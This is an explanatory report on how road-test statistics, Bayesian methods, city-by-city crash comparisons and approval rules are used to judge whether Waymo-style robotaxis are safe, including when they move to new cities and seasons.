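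Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Its successor Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and has said it drives over 4 million miles a week, so it must have passed 275 million miles in July. This does not mean it has passed the RAND test, because Waymo's published comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries and so does not show that the distance was free of deaths. Waymo also used several versions of its software and hardware over that distance.

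The same mileage is strong evidence about more frequent events. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. Its figures also imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had 58 over the same distance. Luck may explain part of that difference, but the 95% confidence interval for a count of three ends below nine.

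The required test distance depends on which death rate is used as the benchmark. The US rate that Kalra and Paddock used covers every kind of road and includes motorcycles, whose rate is about 20 times higher. It equals one death per 148 million kilometres, whereas Gottschalk and colleagues put the German figure at one per 250 million kilometres or more. A developer who adopted the German benchmark would have to drive at least 750 million kilometres without a death instead of 443 million.

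### Five premises

The step from a clean record to a claim about future driving rests on five premises:

- different miles are independent trials;
- the failure rate is constant;
- the system stays the same;
- someone notices every failure;
- deployment resembles the test.

Neighbouring miles are not independent when failures come in clusters, as Waymo's entries into freeway construction zones did. A developer can respond by counting longer stretches instead of single miles. Suppose conditions tend to last for 100 miles, so that only separate 100-mile stretches are independent. Then 300 million miles without a failure amount to 3 million failure-free stretches, and at most one stretch in a million contains a failure. That is still one per 100 million miles, but the limit now applies to stretches with failures, and each of them could contain several. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in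 *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider independence an acceptable approximation in many practical situations. This approximation seems more reasonable for crashes that depend on one other driver's mistake than for a software fault that a whole fleet shares.

A rate that varies during the test does less harm. If the failure probabilities in the individual miles are p₁, p₂ and so on, the probability of a clean run is

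(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) ≤ (1 − p̄)ⁿ

where p̄ is their average. A varying rate therefore makes a clean run no more likely than a constant rate with the same average, and the zero-failure bound still holds for that average, though not for each condition separately.

Software updates are a harder problem, because a test that counts only miles driven by the current release starts again every few weeks. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, suggest that old miles might still count if the car has a simple safety subsystem that can stop it without using machine learning. If this subsystem prevents most accidents, the overall failure rate might stay roughly constant while the learned software changes. They call this a first approximation, because each new version of the learned software creates different dangers for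 the subsystem to handle.

Developers can also argue that updates usually make the car better, because disengagements (when a human test driver takes over) have tended to become less frequent per mile as companies gained experience. Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted statistical models to 51 months of such data from Waymo and found the forecasts useful for planning tests. But Zhao and colleagues warn against using the trend as evidence of safety. Test drivers sometimes take over without need and sometimes miss a danger, and they may become less attentive as the car improves. Even a reliable trend would not show that the latest update, which is the one passengers ride with, was an improvement.

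Unnoticed failures weaken a clean record. If observers notice a share d of all failures, n miles without a noticed failure limit the rate of noticed failures to 3/n, so the true rate can be as high as 3/(dn). When half of the failures escape notice, the bound doubles. For crashes, d is probably close to 1, because US rules require companies to report every crash with an alleged injury and the cars record their surroundings. The reporting rules can change during a test, though, and Waymo (2025) notes an amendment that took effect after 16 June 2025. For failures without contact, such as passing a stopped school bus, d may be low and is usually unknown.

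Human crash records are less complete. Waymo cites an estimate that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raises its human injury benchmark to account for them. This adjustment makes the comparison more favourable to Waymo, but without it the benchmark would understate how often people crash.

Test results apply to deployment only if deployment resembles the test. A developer can correct for a known change in the share of driving done in each condition, but more kilometres in the test city can't show that the failure rate in each condition will be the same in a new city.

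### Cities and winters as the sample

The number of miles overstates the evidence when the claim is about a city where the fleet has never driven. Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area account for 89% of Waymo's miles. Suppose that one city in ten has some feature, perhaps an unusual kind of junction, that makes the failure rate unacceptable. If a fleet has driven in five randomly chosen cities, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of them has such a feature, and driving twice as far in the same five cities does not change that chance.

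For a claim about new cities, the cities are therefore the sample. Call a city bad if the car's failure rate there is above the acceptable limit, and suppose that a company has tested in fourteen cities and found none of them bad. With fourteen trials, the exact form of the zero-failure bound gives

1 − 0.05^(1/14) ≈ 0.19

At 95% confidence, up to 19% of all cities could still be bad. To lower this bound to 5%, the company would need to test 59 cities and find no bad ones. By the same formula, three good winters are compatible with up to 63% of winters being bad, because 1 − 0.05^(1/3) is about 0.63. Testing in five cities over the same three winters does not give fifteen independent winters, since a mild year may be mild in all five cities.

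These figures assume the company already knows that each of the fourteen cities is acceptable. Showing this for deaths would take 275 million miles without a death in each city, or 3.85 billion in all. Waymo had driven only 8.6 million miles in Atlanta by June 2026. That distance was enough for injuries, because Atlanta's human drivers would have had about 55 injury crashes over it, and Waymo's rate implies about seven.

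The bound also assumes that the cities are a random sample of those where the company might operate. But companies choose where to launch, and they have reason to begin where driving is easier. Waymo's early cities were mostly dry and warm. If a company starts with the fourteen easiest cities out of a hundred, a clean record in them sets no useful limit on the share of bad cities among the other 86.

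The best reply is that cities resemble one another. American cities share most of their traffic rules, road markings and vehicle models, and the self-driving cars run the same software in all of them. Waymo's figures offer some support for this. Its rate of injury crashes varies by a factor of 1.7, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark varies by a factor of 3.4, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. So Waymo's rate in a sixth city much like these five would probably be of the same order. The evidence is weaker for a snowy city, because none of the five is snowy, and for failures too rare to have much effect on the rate of injury crashes.

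We can calculate how much such knowledge helps. Suppose that before the test an assessor is 80% sure that no city is bad, and has no idea what share is bad if some are. If the fourteen clean cities are random draws, the chance that the next one is bad is then at most about 0.6% for this assessor. This limit holds for any share of bad cities, because a high share would probably have produced a bad city among the fourteen, and a low share makes the next city unlikely to be bad. Most of the improvement on 19% comes from the assessor's initial 80% confidence, which needs evidence other than the fourteen cities.

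### Partial prior beliefs

Bayesian statistics can combine earlier knowledge with test results. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and revises it after the test. Few people can justify a complete prior for the rate of fatal crashes, and when a test has few or no failures, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that they had to invent.

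Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few stated beliefs. Many prior distributions are compatible with them, and the assessor uses whichever one gives the least favourable answer. In the example by Zhao and colleagues, the claim to be certified is that the car's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. The assessor states two beliefs:

- With probability θ, here 90%, the car already meets the engineering goal ε, a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers.
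- The rate cannot be lower than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because even a perfectly controlled car can have a burst tyre.

To find the worst prior, we ask where the 90% and the other 10% would do most harm. Among the rates that meet the goal, a clean run is least likely at ε itself, so the worst prior places the whole 90% there. Among the rates that are too high, a clean run is most likely just above p, so it places the 10% there. A clean test then has the least power to separate the two cases. After n clean miles, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is

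θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Before the test, the odds in favour of the car are 9 to 1. For 95% confidence they must reach 19 to 1, so the clean run has to multiply them by 19/9, or about 2.1. This takes

n ≈ ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles,

a quarter of the distance in the RAND calculation. An assessor with only 10% belief in the goal starts at odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles, considerably more than the RAND figure.

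The saving is real only if the 90% prior belief is justified, because the test itself does little more than double the odds. That is a strong belief about a car that has not yet driven on public roads. Zhao and colleagues suggest supporting it with evidence from simulation, the history of similar systems and, above all, a safety subsystem simple enough for engineers to verify. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, object that no standard method exists for turning such evidence into a prior. Until one exists, they recommend a flat prior, which gives every failure rate equal weight and again requires the distance set by the zero-failure bound.

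The method's strictness also limits its use. No amount of clean driving can support a claim more demanding than the goal ε, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates. Deaths greatly increase the mileage required. If 43 people died, the fleet would need 79 billion miles to support a claim of a death rate 20% below the human one, compared with 5 billion in the RAND calculation. After a very long clean record, the fleet would need about 9.2 billion more clean miles to offset one death.

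### Moving to a second city

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a car that moves from City A to City B, in the same country or another, with a separate unknown death rate for each city. The assessor keeps the same beliefs about City A and adds a probability φ that the car is at least as safe in City B. Cars of this type have driven 69 million miles in City A without a death, enough to certify them there at 95% confidence.

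| Belief that City B is no worse | Further clean miles needed in City B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A small doubt greatly increases the mileage required in City B because the worst prior assigns that doubt to the possibility that the car is almost perfect in City A and slightly worse than a human driver in City B. Clean driving in City A would be expected in that case, so it can't reduce the doubt. With φ at 80%, the requirement in City B stays above 157 million miles however far the cars drive in City A.

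Too much clean driving in City A can even increase the number of miles required in City B, an effect Zhao and colleagues describe as "too good to be true". By the same formula, 10 billion clean miles in City A would raise the requirement to about 258 million. A car that exactly met the engineering goal would probably have had a death over such a distance, so the record makes it more likely that the car is nearly perfect in City A. Under the worst prior, a car that is nearly perfect in City A is dangerous in City B.

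City B needs more miles than City A did, even though the assessor thinks it is probably no more dangerous. This is because the assessor had a direct reason to be 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than a human driver in City A, but has only a belief about how City B compares with City A. An assessor who could justify the same 90% directly for City B would need 69 million miles there and no evidence from City A. It is therefore worth checking whether the verification behind the first belief, such as the proof that a safety subsystem works, also covers City B.

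The same calculation applies to a new software version in the same city, with the old version in place of City A. In both uses the answer depends mainly on whether φ is 80% or 99%, and we cannot tell from the model which value is right.

### Doubt about independence

The calculations so far treat the miles as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt that assumption. Their example is a nuclear protection system with a target of at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands, but the reasoning also matters for cars.

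Their model has two parameters: x, the probability of failure on a demand, and λ, the probability that a failure is directly followed by another. The tests are independent if λ equals x. If λ is larger than x, successes and failures come in runs. If λ = 1, the first result repeats forever, so the probability of a clean test is 1 − x for any number of demands. A system that fails on 1 demand in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length.

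Suppose an assessor starts out 63% confident that the system meets the target, and gives a 5% chance each to results that cluster in this way and results that alternate. If the assessor were certain that the tests were independent, confidence would approach 100% as clean tests accumulated. By Salako and Zhao's formula, the guaranteed confidence instead peaks at about 83% after some 22,000 clean tests and falls to about 17% after a million. The possibility that results alternate has no visible effect on these figures. Few systems are good enough to pass a million independent tests, so such a record starts to suggest that the tests could not have revealed a failure, perhaps because they were too easy or because failures went unnoticed.

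A fall to 17% is a worst case because it requires a system that either always passes or always fails, whereas a car that misjudges one junction usually handles the next. Salako and Zhao also report preliminary results in which clustering matters much less if the assessor assigns some probability to the software having no faults. But a robotaxi fleet that repeats the same easy streets is close enough to the extreme case for the warning to apply. A developer can address this by showing that the tests were hard enough to expose faults, for example by planting known faults and checking that the tests catch them.

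### Bootstrapping confidence

The approaches above all try to certify a failure rate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, ask only how likely the fleet is to get through the next few months without a mishap. That may be enough for a regulator who can renew or withdraw a permit.

In their simplest model, the assessor believes with some probability, say 90%, that the system has no dangerous fault. In the other 10% of cases it has one and will eventually fail. The worst fault is one of intermediate frequency. If it caused frequent mishaps, it would probably have shown itself already, and if it caused them very rarely, it would probably stay hidden for a while longer. Let u be the probability that a faulty system would have survived the past period. The probability that the system now survives a further period five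 times as long is

(0.9 + 0.1u⁶) / (0.9 + 0.1u)

which is lowest, at about 94%, when u is around 0.7. Past safe operation therefore supports a future period about five times as long at close to 95% confidence. A pilot fleet of constant size that has driven for two months without a mishap can continue for another ten, and the permitted period grows as long as nothing goes wrong.

A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster because it covers more distance each month. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, one year of safe operation supports only about another year and a half. If the company doubles production after five years, the supported period drops from 7.2 years to 5.8 and then recovers.

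The model assumes that neither the vehicle nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues note that after a change for the better, the old evidence is still valid and can only make the estimate too pessimistic. They think traffic may become less dangerous as automated cars become more common. But two summer months without incident are not good evidence that the next ten will be safe if those include a winter, even with the same cars in the same city. If the assessor is 90% sure that a move to a new city creates no new danger, and can guarantee nothing otherwise, the 94% falls to 0.9 × 0.94, or about 85%. A cautious developer would start again with a small fleet after such a move, and would do the same when the first snow falls.

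The initial belief in "no fault" is also a strong assumption. Bishop and colleagues find it plausible for a heavy truck in a mine or a crane in a factory, where a simple safety monitor may be enough. For a car in ordinary traffic, they replace "no fault" with a failure rate low enough to hardly matter over the period in question. At first, this weaker belief would probably support only very short periods.

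In the simple model, a single mishap reduces confidence to zero because it proves that the system has a fault. That is sensible for a serious accident in the first 100,000 kilometres, but too harsh for a large fleet. A system that meets a limit of one mishap per 100 million kilometres has a 10% chance of at least one in its first 10 million, and a 50% chance by 70 million. Bishop and colleagues say they can't yet tell with their method whether such a mishap was bad luck or a sign of an unacceptable rate.

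### Rare surprises

Safety expert Philip Koopman has long argued that fixing the failures a fleet encounters may do little to prevent the next one. How much such fixes help depends on whether the surprises on the road are of a few common kinds or many rare ones.

A fleet that fails once per 100,000 miles because of surprises it can't handle might face ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once per million miles, or 1,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 million miles. After 10 million miles, it has met about 100 surprises in either case. If there are ten kinds, it has almost certainly seen them all, and fixing them removes nearly all of its failures. If there are 1,000 kinds, it has seen only about 95 of them, and fixing those reduces the failure rate by less than 10%.

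A developer can get some idea of which world it is in from its own records. In the first, the same surprises keep coming back. In the second, about 90 of the 100 surprises are of kinds seen only once so far, and that share is a fair estimate of the share of the next surprises that will be new. Betschinske and colleagues describe published methods with a similar purpose, which estimate how likely a set of driving data is to lack some type of scenario. They also caution that collecting more data in the wrong places may not complete the set.

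A driving system's test record measures how many surprises remain on the streets where it was tested, but a new city can have different rare surprises. A surprise need not cause a failure, though. A car that slows down or stops whenever it is unsure may handle thousands of unanticipated situations safely, as long as stopping is safe there, which it often isn't on a freeway or in a flood.

### Shorter road tests

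Betschinske and colleagues looked for ways to shorten road testing without lowering the standard of proof. They reviewed ten approaches against ISO 21448, the international standard for dangers that arise when equipment works as designed but its function is inadequate. The standard's example for automatic emergency braking uses the same formula as the zero-failure bound, but with a confidence level of only 67%. Reaching 95% would require 2.7 times the distance.

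Developers can shorten a test by counting an event that happens more often than the harm itself. An emergency brake that activates without reason can cause a rear-end collision, but usually there is no car close behind. If 1 in 100 unnecessary brakings leads to a collision, a developer can allow 100 times as many brakings as collisions, and the test becomes 100 times shorter. The developer has to know this ratio, which may vary by place because drivers follow more closely in some cities than in others.

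A related approach estimates separately how often a dangerous situation occurs and how often the system fails in it. This suits a move to a new city, because local traffic data could show how often lanes are closed or children cross, and tests elsewhere could supply the probability of failure per encounter. But that probability may depend on details of the encounter that differ between cities. Betschinske and colleagues also found no established way to adjust values from earlier systems for a new one.

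Developers could also choose routes with many difficult situations and weight the results to reflect ordinary driving. This technique is established in simulation, but Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had used it to justify a shorter road test. They doubt anyone can describe real routes in enough detail to calculate the weights.

Near misses can also be used to estimate how often collisions would occur. Extreme value analysis fits a statistical curve to the closest calls, for instance the shortest times to collision, and extends it to estimate the collision rate. In studies of ordinary human driving, the estimates agreed with accident statistics, and the method required much less distance than a test that counts only collisions. However, the estimates depended strongly on how the researchers measured closeness. A fleet in a new city would collect near misses within weeks, which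 could give an early warning that the city is more dangerous than the old one. The method would miss failures that have no near misses, such as driving into a closed lane without reacting.

Sequential testing lets a developer check the results during the test. In an ordinary test, a failure means starting again, and extending the test after a failure makes it easier for a bad system to pass by luck. Repeated attempts also make this easier. A system exactly at the unacceptable limit passes a single 95% test one time in twenty, but if the developer makes ten attempts without meaningfully improving it, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once. Sequential tests control this risk when failures occur. However, with the same protection against bad systems, they can shorten a failure-free test only by rejecting most good systems.

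Simulation and staged scenarios can create situations that a fleet would rarely encounter, but Betschinske and colleagues found no accepted way to convert a number of scenarios into an equivalent distance. They acknowledge that their ratings of the ten approaches are subjective. They conclude that every approach has gaps or other serious weaknesses and that none can fully replace driving on real roads.

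## How developers and regulators extend evidence to new cities and seasons

Nothing fully replaces driving on real roads, so a developer has to collect some of its evidence in each new city. Waymo does this first with a specialist behind the wheel, then without one, and later with paying passengers.

### Entering a new city

Waymo's cars arrived in the Detroit area in November 2025, according to the Arizona Daily Star. The company mapped its planned service area and adapted its software to local lighting and traffic-safety arrangements. Specialists then rode in the cars for months while Waymo's staff worked with local officials. Driverless testing began in October 2026. Only employees will be able to ride at first, and Waymo has not said when the public can. The analyst Sam Abuelsamid expects limited access by the end of the year and a general opening early in 2027. If he is right, the cars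 will have spent one winter in Detroit with specialists on board, but only part of one without them, before the service opens to everyone.

The later stages can be short. In San Diego, Waymo tested with safety drivers from early 2026 and announced on 8 July that employees would soon ride without them (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo is starting robotaxi service in San Diego*, 2026). It began admitting the public gradually on 2 September, bringing its service to 14 US cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). Six weeks later, anyone in the city could hail a car (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Las Vegas became the fifteenth city in late September (Clubic, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*).

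Denver followed San Diego's schedule until September, so its employee phase took place in July and August. Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities* reports that Waymo chose Denver partly because its cold weather is useful for testing. However, driverless cars could not have driven in snow there before the public began riding in them.

Public access also starts small. When Waymo opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in February 2026, it invited only selected riders (CBS News, *Waymo's driverless taxis are now available in Dallas*). In Denver, the driverless cars started in a few neighbourhoods. Later extensions can be large. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five cities within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). One of them, San Diego, had opened to everyone less than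 two weeks earlier. A new suburb can differ from downtown as much as one downtown differs from another, so extending service within a city like this is also a domain shift.

Tesla and Amazon's Zoox also carry passengers without a driver, on a much smaller scale. Zoox planned to offer rides to some members of the public in Austin and Miami in late 2026, which suggests a similar sequence. Neither company publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't compare the results.

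### Which release evidence is local

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo describe twelve criteria that the company reviews before it approves a release. Reviewers judge each release for a particular context, made up of the vehicle and its operations, the operational design domain (ODD), the target locations and the size of the fleet. A move to a new city therefore changes the context even if the software stays the same.

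The definitions of the criteria suggest which evidence could carry over to a new place, though the paper does not sort the criteria by place. The table covers the six criteria that deal most directly with behaviour on the road.

| Criterion | What reviewers assess | What the new city can change |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Conflicts that other road users start, scored against a model driver | Which conflicts are common |
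| Predicted collision risk | Real and simulated collisions and near misses, against a human benchmark | Traffic and the human crash rate |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars | Fast roads, congestion and fleet size |
| Rules of the road | Test scores and rates of violations | State and city traffic rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Encounters with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Who uses the streets, and how |
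| High severity | Dangerous scenarios, including how often new ones turn up | Scenarios that other cities lack |

Evidence about collision avoidance probably carries over to new cities best. Waymo compares its system's collision avoidance with that of a modeled human driver who is unimpaired and watching the conflict. If another car runs a red light at a given speed and distance, the physics of braking is the same in Detroit as in Phoenix. But the two cities differ in how often such conflicts occur and in what share of them happen on ice.

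If a developer keeps finding new dangerous scenarios after months of testing in a city, its list of them is still incomplete. A low rate of new discoveries is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because a summer of testing can find every summer scenario and still miss the winter ones.

Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets. They also write that nobody can yet combine the risks from all sources into one number, so the final decision relies on both measurements and judgement. Outsiders can see which questions Waymo asks about a city, but not how many local miles it requires or what result would stop a launch. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a system is ready.

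Waymo argues that good results after each release also build confidence in the procedure, and therefore in its next use. This is reasonable, because approving bad releases would eventually lead to bad crash rates. But the company has published crash comparisons for only five cities. Even if all five are counted as successes and treated as a random sample, the procedure could fail in up to 45% of cities (at 95% confidence). The recalls over floods, school buses and construction zones also show that Waymo has used the procedure to approve software with faults that did not show up in crash rates.

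### Crash rates by city

Waymo compares crashes involving its driverless cars up to June 2026 with those of human drivers on the same types of street. Waymo's own researchers made the comparison using methods from their peer-reviewed papers, and the company publishes the underlying data. The comparison excludes freeways and counts every crash in which a Waymo hit something or was hit, regardless of fault. The table gives crashes with any injury per million miles. Waymo shows its confidence intervals only as bars on a chart, so the intervals here are calculated from the number of crashes its rates imply.

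| City | Million miles | Waymo's rate (95% interval) | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 (0.42–0.74) | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 (0.50–0.87) | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 (0.66–1.12) | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 (0.26–0.93) | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 (0.33–1.67) | 6.44 | 87% |

The whole interval lies well below the human benchmark in each city. Atlanta's interval is the widest, but even its upper end is about a quarter of the human rate. On these figures, the reduction in injury crashes holds in all five cities, and chance does not explain it.

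The strength of the evidence on crashes with a serious injury or a death depends on the city. The published rates imply that the fleet had one such crash in Phoenix, two in the Bay Area and none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about nine in Phoenix, 32 in the Bay Area, ten in Los Angeles, four in Austin and two in Atlanta. The evidence that the fleet is safer is clear in Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles. In Austin, the zero-failure bound is 0.14 per million miles, just under the human benchmark of 0.17, but a two-sided interval would reach slightly above the benchmark. In Atlanta, the bound is 0.35 and the benchmark is 0.22. A fleet with the same serious-crash rate as Atlanta's human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of driving this many miles without a serious crash, so nobody can tell yet whether the fleet is safer there. A total of about 14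 million miles without a serious crash would bring the bound below the benchmark.

Deaths are too rare to compare in any of the five. According to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data*, federal records list one death in a crash involving a Waymo between June 2025 and May 2026. In that crash, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and was hit by another car.

The other ten cities have no published comparison. The miles in the table account for all 271.3 million that Waymo has published, although the company had carried passengers in Dallas and three other cities since February. Waymo left Atlanta out of the comparison in 2025 because it had too few miles there.

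We can also check whether the Phoenix result has lasted. Up to December 2025, Waymo's rate there was 0.58 injury crashes per million miles, over 68.6 million miles. The newer total implies about 12 more crashes in the following 23.5 million miles, or 0.51 per million. The rate did not get noticeably worse with newer software and a much busier service, but 12 crashes are too few to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

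A single national percentage can't be used to predict how much a driving system will reduce crashes in a new city, because the reduction also depends on the types of crash that happen there. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Suppose these reductions carry over to a city where human drivers' injury crashes are split evenly between the two types. Waymo's cars would have 72% fewer injury crashes there. If a fifth were intersection crashes and four fifths were rear-end crashes, the reduction would be only 58%, even though the cars drove equally well.

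### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then kept the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

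The results varied by city, however. IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. The Austin sample was small because Waymo began only limited operation there in 2024, so the 4% difference is not evidence that its cars were worse than human drivers.

San Francisco is more puzzling, because it has the smallest reduction of the three larger samples here but the largest in Waymo's table. Unlike Waymo's table, the IIHS analysis includes crashes that only damaged property. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the low figure. California's statewide records give this some support, because some police agencies submit only some of their non-injury crashes, or none. If San Francisco's records omit many such crashes, the human rate looks too low and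 Waymo's advantage too small. This explanation is plausible but untested, so injury crashes are the safer basis for comparing cities for now.

IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because federal rules require all developers to report crashes but not miles, and Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily. The researchers found ten Zoox crashes serious enough to report to the police, but whether that is a good record depends on how far Zoox's vehicles drove.

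*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among a company's cars with the mix among human drivers, which requires no mileage data. If rear-end crashes make up half of a company's crashes and a fifth of human drivers' crashes, its cars have a different pattern of risk. The method covers every company that files reports, but it can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

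### Matching the human benchmark

Human crash rates also vary by street and hour. Suppose people have eight injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 3.2. If they did three fifths of their driving downtown, it would be 5.6. A robotaxi fleet that does three fifths of its driving downtown and has four injury crashes per million miles is therefore safer than people driving the same streets in the same proportions, though its rate is above their 3.2 average.

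Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, turned this into a method for Waymo, where all of them worked. They divided three counties into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated the human crash rate in each. With λₛ as the human rate in cell s and mₛ as Waymo's miles there, the matched benchmark is

(m₁λ₁ + m₂λ₂ + … + mₖλₖ) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ)

The benchmark applies the weighted average used earlier for a driving system's failure rate to human drivers. The researchers call it "dynamic" because it changes as Waymo's driving spreads to other parts of a county. They used human crash data from 2022 and 21.9 million of Waymo's driverless miles. The size of the adjustment depended on crash severity.

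| Place and type of match | Change in the human benchmark |
|---|---|
| San Francisco, by location | 10% to 47% higher |
| Maricopa County (Phoenix), by location | 12% to 20% higher |
| Los Angeles County, by location | 7% lower to 34% higher |
| San Francisco, by time of day | 2% lower to 16% higher |

The benchmark rose in San Francisco and Phoenix because Waymo's miles were concentrated in cells where people crash more often. In Los Angeles it rose for injury crashes but did not change significantly for crashes with a serious injury or a death.

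Cells of this size still mix quiet streets with dangerous junctions. Chen and colleagues chose them because police reports often give imprecise locations and traffic counts are sparse on small roads. They also couldn't match place and hour together, because the counts are annual averages. Their time-of-day adjustment used San Francisco data from 2016 that did not separate cars from other vehicles.

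Waymo's current comparison by city matches location but not time of day. A separate Waymo study, *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues), added a new source of data on when people drive. According to Waymo (2026), a comparison matched by place, day and hour over 127 million miles gives 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and more than half of these (189) fall in the eight hours between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. A service that stopped running at 8 p.m. would therefore prevent fewer crashes, even with the same cars on the same streets. Feng Guo, a statistician at Virginia Tech, told Autonomous Vehicle International that a meaningful assessment has to account for differences in risk between regions, types of infrastructure and times of day.

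The comparison between Waymo and human drivers matches weather only by matching location. Waymo notes that none of its five cities has appreciable snowfall, so snow is missing from both its driving data and the human benchmark. A snowy city needs its own human benchmark as well as its own test miles, because human crash rates also change in snow.

Most of these adjustments raise the human rate and so make Waymo look better. Los Angeles, where the reduction is smallest, is the hardest test of how much the result depends on them. If the location match raised the human injury rate by the full 34%, removing both that increase and the correction for the 32% of human injury crashes that never reach the police would lower the human benchmark from 2.49 to about 1.26 per million miles. That is still above Waymo's rate of 0.86 and the top of its interval, 1.12, so the direction of the result does not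 depend on either adjustment. The reduction would shrink from 65% to 32%, but that is a very pessimistic figure, because it would be wrong to remove the correction for unreported crashes altogether.

Critics also object to the human drivers chosen for comparison. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the view that comparing new, sensor-laden cars with a fleet of old cars and distracted drivers mostly shows the value of automatic braking. An insurance study described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) partly answers this objection. It found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars, so modern equipment explains little of the gap.

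Nobody has yet made the equivalent comparison with sober, attentive drivers. Police reports often record that a driver was drunk, but there are no local figures for how many miles people drive drunk, so nobody can calculate a separate crash rate for sober drivers. Waymo's comparison shows what happens when its cars replace average local driving, so someone who already drives carefully can't infer from it that a robotaxi is safer than they are.

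### What approval rules require

Regulations differ in how closely they tie an approval to a place. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) compares the EU's approval regulation for fully automated vehicles with UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. Both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. The EU regulation makes the criteria for acceptable risk specific to a system's ODD, while the UN regulation's corresponding criteria do not refer to the specific ODD. A developer that wants to add snow to an ODD under the EU rules would therefore have to reassess the risk for the larger ODD.

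A criterion tied to the operational design domain (ODD) does not account for a domain shift within the ODD, such as a move from a dry city to a rainy one. The manufacturer could meet the criterion on average in the first city and miss it in the second, even though the approval's wording stayed the same. To prevent this, the regulator would also have to ask for the expected share of driving in each condition.

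*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) proposes an approach to type approval that could extend safety evidence to new cities. For each scenario in the operational design domain (ODD), the assessor multiplies how often it occurs by the probability of a crash and by the harm a crash would cause, then adds up the results for all scenarios. For a new city, the authority could ask mainly for new figures on how often each scenario occurs there.

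Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires its safety principles to aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, which is a more demanding standard than the average driver. An authorisation under the Act also specifies the locations and circumstances in which the car may drive itself, and the government must monitor how authorised vehicles perform. Existing statistics would be hard to use as evidence for this standard because nobody knows how many miles careful and competent drivers cover.

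In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides which areas and roads Waymo's driverless cars may use. Since 2014, the state has also required companies that test self-driving cars to report crashes. Other US states have their own permit rules, so the procedure for the same car can differ from city to city.

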